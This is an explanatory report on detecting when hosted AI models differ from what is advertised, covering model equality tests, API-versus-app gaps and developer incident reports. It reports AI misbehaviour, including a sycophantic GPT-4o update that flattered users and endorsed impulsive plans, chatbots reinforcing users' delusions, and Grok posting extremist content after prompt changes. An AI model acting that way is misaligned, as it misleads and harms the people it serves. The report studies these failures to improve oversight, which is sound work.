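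### Hosts that serve the same open weights

Suppose the benefits office finds five companies that rent out the same open model, one at half the usual price. The cheap host may be efficient, or it may be running a quantized version, and the office can't tell which from a few sensible replies.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin designed Model Equality Testing for this problem in 2024. The tester first runs the published weights on a trusted machine and collects several replies to each prompt, which form the reference sample. The tester then sends the same prompts to the host with the same settings, and calculates a distance between the two sets of replies:

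D² = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two host replies) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference reply and a host reply).

If the host serves the same model, a reference reply and a host reply are as similar as two replies from one source, so D² is close to zero.

In the simplest case, each reply is a single verdict, and two replies have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the published model answers "eligible" 70% of the time and the host's model 80%. Two replies from the published model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two from the host's model with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.62. D² is then 0.58 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.02. For longer replies, the method counts the positions at which two texts agree, so texts that diverge early are less similar than texts that diverge late. A permutation test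 shuffles the labels that mark which model each reply came from, to show how large D² would be by chance.

With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% against a range of alterations, including quantization and further training. In summer 2024, Irena Gao and her co-authors applied it to 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed in distribution from those of Meta's published weights. At the 5% level, one or two of 31 identical endpoints would fail the test by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. The differences don't show that the hosts' models were worse, and these results are now more than two years old.

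### Missed substitutions and false alarms

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests like this have little power to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model on only some requests.

If a host sends a share *s* of requests to the cheaper model, D² shrinks to *s*² times its value for a complete switch. When one request in ten goes to the cheaper model, D² is 1% of that value, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect the switch. A host that switched models only at busy hours could easily pass a test done during a quiet period.

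Cai and colleagues also found false alarms. A host running the same weights as the reference copy can fail the test if it uses different serving software. The cause can be a different template for wrapping the user's message or, if the tester collects enough replies, differences in rounding. To guard against false alarms, a tester can run the reference copy on two serving programs and measure how much the results differ. A host is suspicious only if it differs from the reference by clearly more than that.

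Model Equality Testing can also miss subtle changes. It did much worse than log probability tracking in Chauvin and colleagues' validation experiment.

Hosts can also run the right weights with the wrong settings, which a check of the weights would not detect. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on several hosts, using problems from a mathematics competition. Simon Willison's *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025) lists a score of 93.3% for several of them, 80% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old serving software that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and used "medium" for everyone.

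A gateway such as OpenRouter adds another place where settings can change. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, began a study of closed models through OpenRouter, but found that scores differed by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale from those they got directly from the developers. They didn't identify the cause, and switched to the developers' own APIs. This is weak evidence about gateways in general, but the office should still test the route its software will use, since doing so takes little effort. It should also repeat the test regularly, because most of the shifts that Chauvin and colleagues detected were in open-weight models.

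### From the API to the chat app

For a closed model, the tester has no reference copy and can only compare the developer's channels with each other. Most researchers test the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but most people use the app, which may add a system prompt, safety filters, web search, memories of earlier chats and its own reasoning effort setting.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison so far in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot interface, with five runs per question.

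Six of the nine tests measure general abilities such as arithmetic and school science, using 858 questions selected from much larger sets. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and AA-Omniscience consists of hard factual questions. The ninth test, AITA, measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It uses posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a version that reverses who is at fault, and a model fails the pair if it sides with the writer both times.

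The researchers tried to keep other differences out of the comparison. Their software waited until a session was ready for every model and channel, then sent the question to all of them within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one channel. They sent all requests from one network and used the same subscription level for all accounts with a provider, in case the provider routes customers differently. They used new accounts, switched off memory and other personalization, and started each run with a fresh browser profile. They also disabled web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's app has no such switch, so they added "Please do not use web search" to every Gemini prompt in both channels.

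Formatting can't explain much of the difference either. The team converted both channels' replies to plain text and scored them with the same software. A researcher checked 1,280 replies by hand and found that the software had read 98.7% of them correctly.

The table gives the API's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, and the test-retest agreement in each channel. Agreement is the percentage of pairs of runs in which the model was right both times or wrong both times.

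| System | API's lead in accuracy | Agreement, API | Agreement, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 97.1 | 96.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

Overall, the API scored 3.4 points higher in accuracy (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6) and 2.1 points higher in agreement (1.8 to 2.4). Of the 63 combinations of system and test, 42 showed a significant difference in accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons, and the API was more accurate in 40 of those.

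The paper's main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix says that all 200 BBQ questions went through a single session, with the earlier ones still in the conversation. This could matter because Zhang and colleagues found that earlier questions and answers can make a model less stable. However, when Wang and colleagues reran BBQ with a new chat for each question, Claude Haiku scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%. Whichever procedure the main runs used, the choice probably made little difference to the BBQ scores.

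They also found that the hour of the day when a request was sent explained at most 0.11% of the variation in correctness for any system, and the day of the week at most 0.04%. This is another reason to doubt that hosted models are much more accurate at some hours than at others, although many of the questions were too easy to reveal a small dip.

### Where the differences are concentrated

The average gap depends heavily on AITA, the sycophancy test. The API led by 11.9 points on AITA and by an average of 2.4 points on the other eight tests. Claude Haiku passed 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% in the app. This large difference in behaviour doesn't mean that the app's model has less knowledge or poor reasoning. For most purposes, the 2.4-point figure is a better guide to the loss of accuracy.

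GPT 5.4 Thinking had an unusually large gap on WinoGrande, a test of working out which person or thing a sentence refers to. It scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app. Across the five runs, all on 8 March 2026, the gap had a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with about 4 expected by chance. The model's snapshot is dated 5 March, so OpenAI may still have been rolling it out, and different accounts may have reached different versions. Skipped reasoning wouldn't fully explain the app's score, because GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning switched off.

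The gap in agreement comes mostly from ChatGPT. Its two systems lost 5.6 and 3.9 points in the app, while the other five lost about 1 point on average. Differences between accounts may explain part of this, since the team rotated the runs among five ChatGPT accounts. In a separate check on BBQ, three ChatGPT accounts scored 90.7%, 93.8% and 93.9%. That spread is compatible with chance but doesn't rule out a real difference.

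The channel also affected how the seven systems ranked against each other. The correlation between the API and app rankings averaged only 0.52 over the nine tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and ranged from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience. The order barely changed where the systems differed widely, as on AA-Omniscience. On GSM8K, the API scores all lay between 97.9% and 99.1%, a difference of about three questions out of 237, so two sets of runs through the same API might also have ranked the systems differently. A null test, such as comparing rankings from different API runs, could have shown this. The 0.52 average therefore probably overstates how much the channel changes the order.

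### Is the gap as large as a model upgrade?

According to the paper's abstract, moving from the API to the app can reduce ChatGPT's performance as much as going back a full model version. This claim is based on a 4.6-point drop for GPT 5.4 Thinking in the app and an average difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

The 4.5 is an average of absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether the newer model did better or worse. The newer model did worse on eight of the nine tests and better only on AITA, where it gained 14.4 points. With the signs included, it scored 1.3 points lower on average.

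The abstract also omits which versions the team compared. The upgrade figure compares GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 Instant (GPT 5.4 with reasoning off), while the app figure is for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The two figures therefore cover different products and are different kinds of average.

A fairer comparison uses absolute differences for both, which gives 5.0 points for the channel and 4.5 for the version. The channel difference is larger only because of WinoGrande. Without that test, it is 3.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the version. Changing the channel can shift scores by about as much as this version change did, but the result doesn't show that app users lose the benefit of an upgrade.

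### What system prompts explain

The apps' system prompts may explain why answers were less consistent in the apps than through the API. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of these prompts, which may be incomplete or out of date, to API requests for five of the systems. Test-retest agreement through the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the apps' 94.8%.

The prompts didn't reliably bring the API's accuracy closer to the app's. The researchers report that the average absolute gap went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 results they list give lower averages, 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, but the API still didn't match the app on either calculation.

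In the signed averages, the API led the app by 3.4 points across these five systems without the prompts and by 0.5 points with them. The prompts removed most of the API's average lead but created new mismatches on individual tests. The worst was on HellaSwag, where the prompt lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's API score from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the app scored 91.3%. Excluding that result, the API's average lead with the prompts is 1.1 points.

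System prompts may still account for much of why apps tend to score lower, but the circulated prompts clearly don't reproduce the apps. An evaluator who pastes one into an API request therefore can't assume that app users would get the same results.

Other settings had less effect. Varying the randomness of replies did not significantly change accuracy in any of eight comparisons, which covered four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. Varying the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight comparisons. The experiment used only three runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

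### The gap can run either way

Scores were usually higher through the API than in the app. One exception was GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ, which scored 91.5% through the API and 93.9% in the app. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for the same model and benchmark, with 81.9% through the API and 79.1% in the app.

The two studies used different samples of questions, and Wang's team used paid business accounts while Encarnación's used ChatGPT without logging in. The second difference in results also just missed statistical significance. Still, a developer who read only one study would have wrongly predicted the other's results.

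Encarnación and colleagues also turned web search on and off in both channels. They used 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and ran each question three times per condition. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Web search | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| BBQ | On | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5 | 85.9 |
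| SafetyBench | On | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SafetyBench, turning on search reduced accuracy by about 8 points through the API and by less than 2 through the app, so the app was less accurate than the API without search but more accurate with it. The effect of the channel therefore depends on whether search is on, and a study that tests only one search setting can't give a general answer.

On health questions, the differences between the app and the API reversed from one version of a model family to the next. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patient questions from a medical website three times each through both channels. With GPT-5.3, the app asked for more information in 76% of replies and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% for the app and 77% for the API. The app's replies were also easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3 but harder to read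 with GPT-5.4. Using the difference measured on GPT-5.3 to estimate the app's behavior from API results would therefore have made the estimate for GPT-5.4 worse.

The medical content varied much less. Pu and colleagues recorded which level of care each reply mentioned, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and found no significant difference between channels beyond the usual variation between runs. But 50 questions are too few to rule out a rare, dangerous difference. A reply can also mention a level of care without recommending it, for example by saying that the patient doesn't need to go to an emergency department.

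The team later tested ChatGPT Health, a mode of the app for health questions. They selected it for all 50 questions, but it started for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. This is an unusually visible example of an app treating requests differently according to their content. Someone asking about a sick child might get a different service from someone asking about their own symptoms, and an API test would not reveal the difference.

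Scarso and colleagues found the largest gaps when they asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim from 0 to 100. The claim, based on the writings of Frank Salter, extended real findings about kinship to argue that migration threatens the "genetic interests" of ethnic groups, an argument mainstream biologists reject. These are some of the average ratings from February 2026.

| Model | API | App |
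|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

The average of 5.5 for Grok 4.1 Fast in the app is misleading, because 13 of the 15 ratings were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were a malfunction, since they came without any explanation and the reasoning versions of Grok never gave a 0. Three months earlier, the same model had averaged 74.8 through the API and 71.7 in the app.

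Refusals also depended on the channel. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 runs in the app but rated it 25 in all 20 runs through the API. A safety audit that tested only one channel would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other on this question.

All these ratings concern a single claim, so they don't show how much each model's answers differ between channels in general. The API runs also used a temperature of zero, while the apps used whatever their developers had set. A higher temperature could explain why the app's ratings varied more, and perhaps the smaller gaps between channels, but it is unlikely to explain a shift from 75 to zero or from 25 to a refusal every time.

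### How much of the disagreement comes from the channel?

Encarnación and colleagues measured how often answers differed between the API and the app, and between runs on the same channel. With search off, two API runs chose different answers to a BBQ question 8.9% of the time, two app runs 10.0% of the time, and an API run and an app run 13.0% of the time.

The two self-disagreement rates average about 9.5%, so switching channels added roughly 3.5 percentage points. Across both benchmarks and both search settings, it added about 3 to 4 points. In a statistical model of all the pairs, disagreement was more likely between channels than within them, so the effect is real, but it is smaller than ordinary self-disagreement.

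Overlap in cited sources should also be compared with the overlap between replies from a single channel. Encarnación and colleagues found that, with search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared in both channels. Pu and colleagues found that two replies from one channel shared only 17% to 18% of the pages they cited, compared with 11% for replies from different channels. Most of the variation in sources was therefore present even within one channel. The two studies calculated overlap differently, so the 4% and the 11% aren't directly comparable.

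Wording differed far more clearly. On BBQ without search, word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.15 between an API reply and an app reply, compared with 0.59 between two API replies and 0.40 between two app replies. One reason is that the API often gave an answer without an explanation. On SafetyBench without search, it did so 39% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the app. The benefits office may or may not want an explanation, but leaving it out doesn't make the decision inconsistent.

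### Long conversations and a retest

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT app with the API in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Unlike single questions, these can reveal how a difference develops over a conversation. The opening messages involved conspiracy theories, signs of mania and similar subjects. The language model Kimi K2 played a trusting user, and ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5 replied.

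Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model and channel | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
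| ChatGPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, with a harmful score 5.3 points higher (standard error about 2). Kirgis and colleagues report the opposite pattern for ChatGPT-5, but the evidence is weak and the direction remains uncertain. The difference in harmful behaviour was 0.3 points (standard error about 0.8), and even the difference in helpful behaviour was less than two standard errors.

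The simulated user responded to whatever the chatbot wrote, so only the opening message was the same in both channels. An encouraging first reply may make the user more excited, which then draws another encouraging reply. This makes the test realistic, but a small difference between channels could grow into a large one, or two conversations could diverge by chance. With one conversation per opening message in each condition, the tester can't tell which of these happened for any particular message. For ChatGPT-4o, the channels differed most at the start in how much they reinforced delusions and raised the emotional tone, and after turn 15 they were about equally bad.

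The graders also often disagreed about individual replies, with a correlation of only 0.41 between their scores. The broad pattern still holds, because GPT-5's grades for the same conversations showed a similar one.

The team then compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results for the same 14 opening messages. The creator of SpiralBench, the benchmark on which the team had based their test, had run the August conversations. ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both rounds. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but more helpful than harmful behaviour in October.

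GPT-5 graded both rounds of this comparison. Its grades put the October ratio at about ten to one in favour of helpful behaviour, but the ratio from the human grades in the table is only 2.6 to one. The reversal is probably real, but its size depends on the grader.

Kirgis and colleagues present the reversal as a sign that the same endpoint can change within weeks. It can, but this endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, was an alias. OpenAI's documentation said that it "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so it was supposed to change whenever the app's model did. The reversal therefore isn't evidence that a fixed snapshot drifted. The October conversations also went through OpenRouter, while the August ones seem to have used OpenAI's endpoint directly. ChatGPT-4o's steady results suggest that the change of route wasn't responsible, though they can't rule it out for ChatGPT-5.

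The retest shows why timing matters when comparing channels. If the tester had run the app in August and the API in October, the change in the model would have looked like an enormous difference between the channels. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by sending each question through both channels within seconds. Pu and colleagues couldn't avoid it for ChatGPT Health, which they tested in August 2026, four months after the API.

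### What outsiders cannot confirm

None of these studies can establish that the app and the API ran the same snapshot. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the closest API name they could find in documentation and on the screen, and they call this uncertainty a central limitation. An alias such as gpt-5-chat-latest offers somewhat more assurance, because OpenAI said it tracked the model used in the app. But OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might send sensitive conversations to a different model, and Kirgis's team found no indication that the API did the same.

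Grok shows how hard it is to infer the cause from outputs. In late October 2025, Grok 4 in the app gave the pseudo-scientific claim ratings from 10 to 92. About two weeks later, its ratings were all between 70 and 75, averaging 71. The API's average for Grok 4 stayed at 24.8 throughout. Elon Musk had meanwhile shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, so a new prompt is one possible explanation. But later that month, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, rated the claim exactly 70 in every API run, so the app might have started using Grok 4 Fast under the old name. The ratings fit both explanations, and xAI published nothing that shows which is correct.

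A crossed design would separate the model's effects from those of everything around it, but outsiders can run only part of one. They can add a system prompt to an API request, but they can't remove the prompt, filters or routing from the app. Log probability tracking can't identify the app's model, because a chat app shows only text. The developer's account of its routing isn't conclusive either, because at least one developer has confirmed that it sent some requests to the wrong servers by mistake.

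The benefits office can measure the difference that affects its applicants without knowing the cause. If clerks will use the app while the office's software uses the API, the office should run the same borderline claims several times through each, on the same days. Running fifty claims five times each takes 250 requests per channel. Wang and colleagues limited their app tests to 150 requests every three hours, and at that pace the office would need about five hours. It should first check whether the app's terms forbid automated use. If they do, a clerk would have to paste the claims in by hand.

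## What developers' incident reports show about failed detection

An outside tester who finds that a model's answers have changed usually has to guess why. The developer can search its logs, undo a suspected change and check whether the problem stops. When the developer publishes its findings, outsiders can learn what broke, how many requests the fault affected and why the developer's own tests missed it.

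These accounts cover only what the developer found and chose to disclose. The main accounts followed public complaints, so they provide little evidence about faults that nobody noticed, and they can't show how common faults are. An admission that internal tests failed is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company. Anthropic's claim that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

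### Three faults at Anthropic

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic serves its Claude models through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs them on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. Three faults began within three weeks in August 2025.

The first error began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but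 it didn't reach every platform until 18 September.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. From 25 August, the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the first public notice, dates the problem with Claude Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August (56.5 hours). The problem affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

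The third fault affected how the software picked each token. Before drawing a token, the software discards very unlikely candidates, so it first has to find the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it on 26 August 2025 when they deployed new code meant to fix the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that made a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens return completely wrong results at certain batch sizes.

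Anthropic confirmed this third fault on Claude Haiku 3.5, later found user reports about Opus 3 that matched it, and could never reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. From outside, this looks like a model's ordinary inconsistency, so a tester who first measured the noise level that week would have counted the fault as normal noise. A null test would also have passed, because both samples came from the same faulty system.

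Different tests suit the second and third faults. A script that checks replies for unexpected alphabets would catch the corrupted text, and Anthropic has since added one. This check needs fewer replies when they are long. If each token had a one in 100,000 chance of corruption, about 1% of 1,000-token replies would contain an error, so 300 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing one. A multiple-choice test with one-letter answers would need about 300,000 replies for the same chance.

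A tester could look for the missing-token fault with prompts whose next token is almost certain, such as a request to repeat a word, because a wrong token would stand out. The tester should send them at many hours of the day, since the fault depended on batch size. Anthropic didn't publish the share of requests that either fault affected, so a tester can't calculate an exact sampling rate from its figures.

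### How many requests it takes

For the routing fault, the shares are known, so the earlier formula for missing a rare trigger, (1 − *f*)ⁿ, works here too, as long as the requests are independent. With a fault in 1% of requests, 100 requests all miss it with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366,

or about 37% of the time. About 300 requests are needed for a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once. The table applies the formula to the shares of Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers.

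| Platform and time | Share affected | Chance that 100 requests all miss | Requests for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 5 August | 0.8% | 45% | 373 |
| Anthropic, worst hour | 16% | almost 0 | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 84% | about 1,660 |
| Google Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 99.9% | over 700,000 |

A request that reaches a wrong server may not reveal the fault, because both correct and wrong servers answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Suppose the correct servers answer 90% of a tester's questions correctly and the wrong ones only 50%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.7%. By the sample-size formula for comparing two rates, the tester needs about 140,000 runs before the fault and as many during it to detect that drop reliably. If 16% of requests go there, accuracy falls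 to 83.6%, and about 435 runs in each period are enough.

A daily accuracy test of ordinary size would therefore have missed the first three weeks of the fault and probably caught its peak. Sending the same questions through Anthropic's API and Bedrock at the same time would also have detected the fault at its peak, when it affected far more of Anthropic's own traffic. A monitor that averages 24 log probabilities, like the one Chauvin and colleagues ran on other providers' endpoints, reduces the effect of a single odd reply to one twenty-fourth, so looking at outliers is better for intermittent faults.

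### Why the requests are not independent

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered a request, the follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. This makes the 37% chance of missing the fault too optimistic. In the extreme case, the first request in a session decides the server for the whole session. A tester who sends 100 requests in one session then samples only one server assignment, and misses a 1% fault 99% of the time. A tester who splits the requests into ten sessions of ten misses it 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Lowering the chance of a miss to 37% takes 100 separate sessions.

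Starting a new session for each request may not be enough, because routing can also depend on the account. In February 2026, OpenAI was rerouting some users' requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the checks mostly apply to whole accounts and that the company plans to move to checks on single requests. In a forum post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user described noticing slower, different replies and finding in their logs that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. A tester could have detected this from the model name in a single reply, but only by using an affected account. Testers should save that name every time and, where the terms allow it, spread requests over several accounts and networks.

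Sticky routing also concentrates the harm on some customers. A benefits office assigned to a wrong server could get worse answers all day while the average across all customers hardly changed. The share of users affected was also well above 0.8%. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its coding assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

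### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, spot-checked replies and released changes to a small group first. Anthropic says these evaluations didn't pick up the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a benchmark that scores only the final answer misses a wrong token in the middle of a calculation if the token doesn't change that answer.

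The company also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Three overlapping faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This matters more for the routing fault than a better benchmark would, because even a perfect evaluation on a correctly configured test server can't detect that some customers' requests are going to other servers.

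Anthropic also disclosed the faults in stages. On 9 September, its status log *Model output quality* (2025) described the routing fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The full account, published eight days later, reported the 16% peak. A researcher who had collected Sonnet 4 data in late August would have needed the full account to judge how badly the fault had affected the data.

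### When the product changes and the API does not

The second Anthropic case was a failure in the product around the model. Claude Code takes a user's instructions, adds a system prompt, settings and the history of the session, and sends all of this to the Claude API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced two months of complaints to three changes in the product and said that the API was unaffected.

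- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once per session, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
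- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction limiting final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and the text between actions to 25. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

A tester who sent the same prompt to the API every hour from February to May, with the same settings, would have found no drift, because none of the three changes affected those requests. Comparing log probabilities instead of answers, or sending more requests, would not have helped. The model behaved as before, but Claude Code was sending it different input. Earlier comparisons of APIs and chat apps found gaps between channels, but in this case one channel got worse while the other stayed the same.

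A test can detect the lowered effort only if it uses Claude Code with its default settings. One recorded request from before 4 March and one from after would show the new effort value, and the number of reasoning tokens would be the next best evidence. A tester who sets the effort explicitly, which is normally good practice, would miss the change. Anthropic notified users within Claude Code, but most kept the new default.

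Finding the forgetting bug requires a session that sits idle for over an hour and then continues for several turns, with a task that depends on earlier decisions. A benchmark that starts every question in a new session cannot find it, however many questions it includes. Even a suitable test might need repeating, because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. If the bug appeared in a random fifth of them, 14 idle sessions would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it depended on the user's set-up, the tester would need to try different set-ups instead.

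The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't say how many tasks that evaluation contained. If 3% means a fall from 80% to 77%, an unpaired comparison needs about 2,900 runs per version to detect it. Comparing the system prompt with a saved copy takes one request, but it shows only whether the prompt changed, not whether the change did harm.

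Detection also depends on how often checks run. The length limit lasted four days, so a weekly check had a 57% chance of running during that time and a monthly check had about a 13% chance. The fault in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, so a weekly check had a one in three chance of running during it, however many requests it sent.

Even a monitor that watches the API can miss a fault if it uses only plain prompts. *Incident History*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's status notices, records a fault on 22 and 23 April 2026 that lasted almost ten hours. It reduced the quality only of some "structured outputs", which are replies that the API forces into a format set by the customer. The benefits office's software might well use this feature to ensure that it always gets one of its three permitted answers, so the office's test requests should use it too.

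### A change that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

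Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results. It had no release test for sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI thinks this helped cause the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. Asking users which version they liked was therefore a poor way to detect it.

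Running more of the same tests wouldn't have helped, but a small test of the right behaviour should have been enough, because the update eventually reached all ChatGPT users of GPT-4o. AITA, the sycophancy test with paired forum posts, is one option. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the change, but if the failure rate had risen from 30% to 50%, about 90 pairs per version would have been enough to detect it. A mathematics test would have missed the change, and so would a monitor on a dated API snapshot, because it would have kept testing an older model.

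### Grok's system prompts

Three changes to the instructions for xAI's Grok in 2025 were easier to see. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February, X users discovered that a system prompt update had stopped the chatbot from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change.

Someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to xAI's statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed and that the problem ended after a few hours. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent unreviewed edits and set up a round-the-clock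 team to handle bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, on 7 July, a software update added obsolete instructions to the bot, which then posted extremist content. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours, so the promised team evidently didn't stop it quickly. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, so a test of the model alone would probably not have found the problem.

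A tester could have caught the May and July faults by asking the bot on X a fixed set of ordinary questions every hour. If one reply in ten had been affected, 29 questions would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected reply. A daily check at a random time would have had a two in three chance of falling within the 16-hour July fault, but only a one in six chance of catching a four-hour fault. The February change could have been detected only by asking about who spreads misinformation, though a single such question might have been enough.

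### What complaints can and cannot detect

In all these cases, users noticed something wrong before the developer published an explanation. Users collectively send far more requests than a tester does, and they use the product in ways that a test set leaves out, such as returning to a session after lunch. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the Claude Code faults.

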